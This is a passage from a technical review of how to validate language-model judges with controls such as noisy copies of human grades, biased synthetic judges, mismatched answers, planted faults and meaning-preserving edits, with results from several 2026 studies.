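| Pairs of models | AlpacaEval | Noisy copy, calculated |
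|---|---|---|
| All | 0.869 | 0.87 |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.730 | 0.72 |
| Less than 5 points apart | 0.517 | 0.50 |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.196 | 0.23 |

The two columns are so similar that random error alone could explain the result. Most pairs of models are far apart, and even a fairly noisy judge gets those right. A developer would not notice this from the ordinary noisy copy, because its overall score is high too, but could notice it by scoring the copy only on close pairs. Under the same assumptions, a judge would need an overall correlation of about 0.98 to reach 0.8 on pairs less than two points apart.

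The choice of reference model can add systematic error. If the reference beats two weak models on every prompt, both score zero and the judge can't separate them. WildBench averages scores against three reference models, which takes three times as many comparisons. Its correlation was 0.455 on pairs less than two points apart, while each reference alone gave zero or less. When Xu and colleagues used several references in AlpacaEval without adding comparisons, the results didn't consistently improve.

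### Answers with more than one valid grade

A person may consider two grades reasonable for the same answer, but most grading tasks make them pick one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing this choice can lead a developer to select the wrong judge.

Suppose 100 people must each label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 40 choose "toxic". The other 60 may all think that only "not toxic" is reasonable, or 30 of them may think that either label is reasonable. A website that removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, where 70 people accept "toxic". The 100 answers are the same in both cases. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one can recover the full set of labels people consider reasonable only if the task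 specifies how to answer when several apply, for example by offering a "maybe" option.

Language models resolve these cases differently. When a model gave a summary the negative label for fluency, the estimated probability that it would also have accepted the positive one ranged from about 10% for one model to 53% for another. A model may therefore disagree with people's forced choices even if it would accept the same labels they would.

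In a test of eight judges on toxic comments, Mistral Small decided most accurately which comments to remove, but it ranked second to last on agreement with forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on agreement, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the final version of the study, which covered 11 tasks and nine judges, Guerdan and colleagues report that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by the full sets of reasonable labels.

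The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second label. They tried a range of values based on the judges' own behavior. The study therefore shows how badly forced choices can mislead a developer, but not how often they do.

A noisy copy can't reveal this problem because it is made from the single labels people were forced to choose. With 10% of those labels flipped, it still agrees with the rest, whatever other labels people would have accepted. For a better control, people need to mark every label they consider reasonable on at least part of the sample. A developer can then build a synthetic judge that always gives a reasonable label but, where people accepted two, gives the one they didn't choose. If people accepted both labels on 20% of the items, this judge would agree with the forced choices on only 80%,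 even though all its labels were reasonable. In the experiments, about 100 items with both a forced choice and a full set of reasonable labels were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete information.

### Biased synthetic judges

The two controls are meant to test the statistic, the sample and the code, not to certify a judge, so the faults above are no reason to drop them. But when a judge scores close to the noisy copy, developers may assume that the judge's errors are as harmless as the copy's. They can test that assumption by adding synthetic judges with systematic errors.

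A lenient judge can have almost the same kappa as a noisy copy of the human grades. In the running example, people passed 140 of 200 answers. A noisy copy with 20 flipped grades turns about 14 passes into fails and six fails into passes, while a lenient judge with the same number of errors only turns fails into passes. The lenient judge's kappa is 0.74, barely below the noisy copy's 0.77, but its specificity is 0.67 instead of 0.90 because it passes a third of the bad answers. The real judge in the example also has a specificity of 0.67, so a developer should report sensitivity and specificity separately.

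A judge that favors length can be made from the human grades by failing the 14 shortest answers that people passed and passing the six longest that people failed. Its confusion table is the same as the noisy copy's, so no statistic based on that table can distinguish the two, but splitting the answers by length can. If the 14 new fails are all among the shorter 100 answers and the six new passes are all among the longer 100, this judge's pass rate is 14 percentage points below the human rate in the shorter half and six points above it in the longer half. The noisy copy's pass rate is about four points below the human rate in both halves. The difference between the halves is 20 points for the biased judge. For the copy, it is about zero, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points.

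Length is worth including because it still sways even fairly strong judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this bias by adding harmless padding to answers and found it fell from 0.547 for a small model to about 0.13 for stronger ones. To simulate bias toward particular systems, a developer can raise or lower all of one system's grades, as DiIanni and Deutsch did.

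Deliberate faults can reveal flaws in a statistic that random noise would not. Hossain and colleagues made groups of judges fail together and tracked the average correlation between the judges' errors. The correlation rose, as it should, when most of the judges failed on the same items, but it could fall when only a small group failed together, even though the majority vote became less reliable. Randomly flipping 1% to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation.

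Biased synthetic judges cover only the faults that someone thinks to build in, and Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could list every bias a judge might have. These judges also show only whether a statistic would detect a fault, so the developer still has to apply the same check to the real judge. If the real judge passes more long answers than people do, length may not be the reason, since long answers may also be more polite or cover different topics. To find out, the developer has to change an answer's length and keep everything else the same.

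## Controls placed in the material being graded

A developer can also control the material the judge grades. Unlike the random judge and the noisy copy, this design tests the judge itself. The developer builds each item so that the correct grade is known from how it was made, and any other grade is the judge's error.

### Answers paired with the wrong question

The easiest way to make an item with a known grade is to pair a question with a good answer to a different one. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) collected answers by five small language models to 11,528 open-ended questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. As a negative control, they shuffled each model's answers so that every answer was paired with the wrong question. This keeps the length and style of the answers the same and breaks only their connection with the questions.

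Three language-model judges graded the answers to 1,000 of the questions on a scale of 1 to 5, once with the answers in their real places and once with them shuffled. Relevancy is how directly an answer addresses the question, and faithfulness is how well it reflects the replies people had posted. The effect size is Cohen's d, here the average gap between an answer's two grades divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

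| Judge | Relevancy: real, mismatched | Effect size | Faithfulness: real, mismatched | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.36, 1.21 | 3.35 | 3.20, 1.11 | 2.42 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.59, 1.21 | 3.48 | 3.18, 1.17 | 2.03 |
| Yi-1.5 | 4.07, 1.20 | 3.21 | 2.85, 1.18 | 2.05 |

A judge that rewarded only fluent writing would have given both versions the same average, so these three do take the question into account. But an answer about breakfast under a question about video games is easy to spot. As Krishnappa and colleagues point out, passing this control doesn't show that a judge can tell a good answer from a mediocre one. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges depend on prompt wording, makes the mismatch harder to spot by using wrong texts that a retrieval score rates about as close to the query as the right ones.

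Mismatched items can also inflate the agreement between judges. The three judges' pairwise weighted kappas for relevancy were 0.91 to 0.94, calculated over real and mismatched answers together. The gaps and effect sizes in the table imply that judges who agreed only on which answers were mismatched would still reach about 0.84.

Krishnappa and colleagues also asked whether measures that pass this control can distinguish the five models. They included two automatic measures that compare an answer with people's replies. Cosine similarity compares the overall meaning of the texts, and BERTScore precision matches individual words.

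| Measure | Effect size, real against mismatched | Largest effect size between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | about 2 | below 0.1 |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Judges, faithfulness | 2.0–2.4 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Judges, relevancy | 3.2–3.5 | 0.40–0.57 |

There is little evidence for the tradeoff they describe between validity (telling real answers from mismatched ones) and discrimination (telling models apart). BERTScore separated the models mainly because it favors short answers, and correcting for length reduced its 0.63 to 0.09. With that correction, it is worse than cosine similarity on validity and no better on discrimination. The judges' relevancy grades also varied with length, but they tended to be higher for longer answers.

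A judge may pass the mismatch control easily and still be unable to rank models. The five models may also have been about equally good, leaving little difference to detect. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge this and say that settling the question would take models with a known difference in quality. A developer can create such a difference by damaging some of the answers.

### Planted faults

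Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted faults into the work of AI agents that look up laboratory results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. From 193 correct runs, she made 416 copies with one fault each, such as a tenfold dose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory check. Six language-model judges graded every run separately and were not told which runs came from the same original.

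Let $b_{10}$ be the number of pairs in which a judge flags only the faulty run, $b_{01}$ the number in which it flags only the correct one, and $n$ the number of pairs. The paired discrimination is

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

This equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of their correct counterparts flagged, which is Youden's $J$ again, with an expected score of 0 for an uninformed judge. The results below are for judges told to check each step:

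| What the judge sees | Δ, fault leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ, fault changes the final answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges given only the final answer flagged about half of the faulty runs. Without the correct counterparts for comparison, a developer might have reported that the judges catch half of all dangerous errors, although they did no better than chance at telling faulty runs from correct ones. When a fault leaves the answer unchanged, no judge could beat chance, because the two answers are identical. The judges did no better when the answer changed, presumably because a misreported laboratory value looks as plausible as the right one without the record.

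Sets of planted faults contain far more errors than ordinary work, so a larger share of a judge's flags will be wrong in actual use. When a judge can see the system's responses, it flags about 88% of runs with a fault that leaves the answer unchanged, and 7% of correct runs. If 5% of real runs had such a fault, only about 40% of the judge's flags would be right.

### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

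A judge might flag a damaged answer only because it reacts to any change in the text. To rule this out, the developer also needs edits that don't change the correct grade. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that makes both kinds of edit. It can rewrite an answer to break the grading rules, which should reverse the verdict, or change the layout, wording or length while keeping the meaning, which should leave the verdict unchanged.

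They tried it on four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. FORTRESS and HarmBench are safety tests with mostly pass/fail grades, and PERSUADE consists of student essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected grade, averaged over the four:

| Version of the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, graded repeatedly | 83% | 68% | 38% |
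| Layout changed (three ways) | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrased | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Made longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Rewritten to break the rules | 50% | 63% | not tested |

The essay results don't support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in meaning or wording. The judges gave the expected grade to only 38% of the unchanged essays, so scores of 35–53% after a change in layout don't show that layout matters. Comparing each judge's grade for the edited text with its own grade for the original would separate the effect of the edit from the judge's existing disagreement with the expected grade. Each test also has only ten items, so a single judge's score of 50% has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

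In another test, the toolkit edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the rules, and another 16 so that they followed them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations and flagged one acceptable record, while Gemini 2.5 Pro missed two and wrongly flagged four. Both were therefore 81% accurate, but a developer who wanted to catch violations should prefer Gemini.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define a separate score for each kind of edit:

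$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{meaningful edit})$$

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some meaningful edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The harmless edits changed the layout, word order or formality. Three people compared each pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and an edit counted only if at least two of them saw the intended effect.

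The researchers asked for graded scores and set each judge's cutoff so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. At those cutoffs, the seven judges had an average $S$ of 0.945 but an average $R$ of only 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an $R$ of 0.561, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, had an $R$ of 0.093. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim than when it made the claim more certain. They did so for 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but for only 21% of those that removed a hedge.

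These judges would have looked excellent on a test of consistency alone. Chen and colleagues prove that neither score limits the other. A judge can keep its verdict with any probability $s$ after a harmless edit and change it with any probability $r$ after a meaningful one, because no edit is both harmless and meaningful. A judge that always gives the same verdict, for example, has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$.

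The sum $S + R - 1$ can separate a valid judge from several kinds of broken judge, so they go too far in also arguing that no single number can do this. The sum is 0 for a constant judge, a coin flip and a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit, and it averages 0.26 for these seven. It doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes, so a developer should report $S$ and $R$ as well.

### Plainly good and bad items, and randomly chosen clauses

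A few plainly good and plainly bad items can expose a broken judge before an expensive experiment. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, wrote 30 such items, five good and five bad for each of three datasets. A judge failed if it scored any bad item above its good counterpart or too often returned grades that the software couldn't read. After Claude Haiku 4.5 gave both items in one pair the same score, they relaxed the rules to allow a single tie.

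The check exposed an error on a criterion for medical conversations that passes a response only if it contains no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a response made up entirely of such questions failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict at its lowest reasoning setting.

A coin-flipping judge would order all 15 pairs correctly about once in 33,000 tries. But a judge that orders 95% of such obvious pairs correctly would also get all 15 right 46% of the time, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

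The main experiment applied a control to the rubric, the written rules that judges follow. An editing model split each rubric into clauses and rewrote those on which five judges disagreed most. Any rewriting might make judges agree more, so Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest. These are the results on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had graded:

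| Rubric | Agreement among judges (Krippendorff's alpha) | Agreement with experts (Kendall's correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Random other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| Whole rubric rewritten | 0.570 | 0.501 |

Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, and the control shows that rewriting just any clauses would not have done so. The control is imperfect because the other clauses had less disagreement to remove. It also can't show whether the editor needed to see the disagreements or only to work on the disputed clauses. The last row helps answer this, because there the model rewrote every clause, including the disputed ones, without seeing where the judges disagreed, and agreement did not rise.

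On SummEval, agreement with experts did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). Disagreement among the judges shows that a clause is ambiguous, but not which reading the experts intended. On the other two datasets, neither agreement among judges nor agreement with experts changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance. A developer who took agreement among judges as a sign of quality would have adopted the new SummEval rubric without evidence that it brought the grades closer to human grades.

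### Detecting a fault and filtering it out

User simulators are programs that act as users so that developers can test AI agents without recruiting people. Other programs grade the simulators. In November 2026, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested those grading programs by planting ten faults in simulated sessions (*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, 2026). For example, they made the simulated user approve broken work, pursue the wrong goal, stop early or favor one agent. Each faulty session had a normal counterpart based on the same real user and the same agent.

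The study measured sensitivity, which is whether a fault reliably lowers the score, and filtering, which is how well a pass mark keeps normal sessions and removes faulty ones. One measure of filtering is the share of normal sessions that pass when only 5% of the faulty ones do.

Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults, while a new set by Zhou and colleagues detected all ten. The comparison somewhat favors the new set, because the same researchers chose the faults and designed the measures. A fault also counts as detected if any one measure in a set reliably falls, even slightly. For example, the new set was counted as detecting early stopping although the normal session won only 56% of the comparisons, with ties counted as half.

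Filtering faulty sessions out of a dataset was much harder. For the five faults that concern a particular user's goals, requirements or manner, the best new measure kept only 10% of normal sessions when the pass mark was set to let through 5% of faulty ones. A random score would have kept 5%.

The measures did better on whole groups of sessions, though their accuracy depended on how common the fault was. A normal group outscored a faulty one 99% of the time when the simulated users favored certain agents in all of the affected sessions, but only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, when they did so in a tenth of those sessions.

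Some faults raised the scores. On VISTA, one of the existing sets, groups that approved broken work almost always outscored normal groups on every measure. Early stopping also improved some of the new scores. The unmodified simulator talked for longer than real people do, so cutting its sessions short partly cancelled that fault and made the sessions look more realistic.

### Faults that are too easy or leave traces

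Planted faults may be simpler than natural ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) had people compare 196 faulty programs written by a language model with faulty programs written by students. People mistook 84% of the model's programs for human work and rated its errors more plausible than the students' (4.27 against 3.78). But most of the model's errors were clean, textbook mistakes in conditions or boundary values. The students' errors were more varied, and 28% fitted none of the specific categories. A judge that finds nearly all of the model's bugs could therefore still miss many of the students' bugs.

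A judge's overall detection rate also depends on the mix of faults. In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), judges found most of the false findings that the researchers had planted in reports, but they undercounted missing findings when a report had more than one. Suppose a judge catches 90% of false findings and 50% of omissions. It would catch 82% of the errors if four fifths were false findings, but only 62% if seven tenths were omissions. Detection rates should therefore be reported separately for each type of fault.

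A planted fault can differ from the one the developer intended. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) had a language model write false answers in Turkish and asked judges to pick the true answer from each pair. One judge was right about 64% of the time in Turkish and 96% in English. The gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 to 500 items.

It came from a software setting that cut the false answers off after a few words, and it disappeared once Ballı corrected the setting. Repeating the experiment could not have revealed the problem, because every repetition used the same setting. Ballı found it by reading the answers, and recommends reading 15 to 20 from each condition before calculating anything.

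Mechanical edits are easier to check. In a second test, a program meant to change a number in each of 50 sentences was set to skip 20 of them. Comparing each sentence with its original identified all 20.

Supposedly harmless edits need checking too. Chen and colleagues found that their editing model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. For 67% of the sentences in one batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the edit had changed what was claimed. Changing the model's instructions didn't help, but automatically rejecting sentences with such phrases reduced the share to 11%.

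Edits can also leave traces that reveal the right grade. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length and punctuation. A predictor picked the preferred text in 99.6% of pairs on a dataset whose labels came from how each text had been generated, and in 55% to 67% of pairs on four public datasets. In one of these, RewardBench, preferred answers had to be no longer than rejected ones, so that judges couldn't succeed by choosing the longer answer. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

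A developer can look for traces by running uninformed judges on the planted items. In *JudgeSense*, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50.0%, and one that chooses by length scores 50.8%. The score of a judge that counts shared words has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 60%, so some leakage remains possible.

The controls complement one another, because each can detect faults that others miss:

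| Control | Fault it can detect | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random judge | A statistic that rewards uninformed grading; leaked human grades | Any fault in the real judge |
| Noisy copy of human grades | Misaligned files, reversed scales, a statistic that responds badly to small errors | Any fault in the real judge |
| Synthetic judge with a built-in bias | A statistic that hides leniency or favoritism | The same bias in the real judge |
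| Answers paired with the wrong question | A judge that ignores the question | Inability to rank relevant answers |
| Planted faults with correct counterparts | Missed faults of the planted types; indiscriminate flagging | Types of fault that nobody planted |
| Edits that should not change the verdict | Reactions to layout, wording or length | A judge that ignores the content |
| Plainly good and bad items | Reversed verdicts and unreadable output | Errors on difficult items |
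| Rewriting randomly chosen clauses | A gain that any rewriting would produce | Judges agreeing on a reading that people don't share |
| Uninformed judges run on the planted items | Traces that reveal the right grade | Traces that nobody thought to test |
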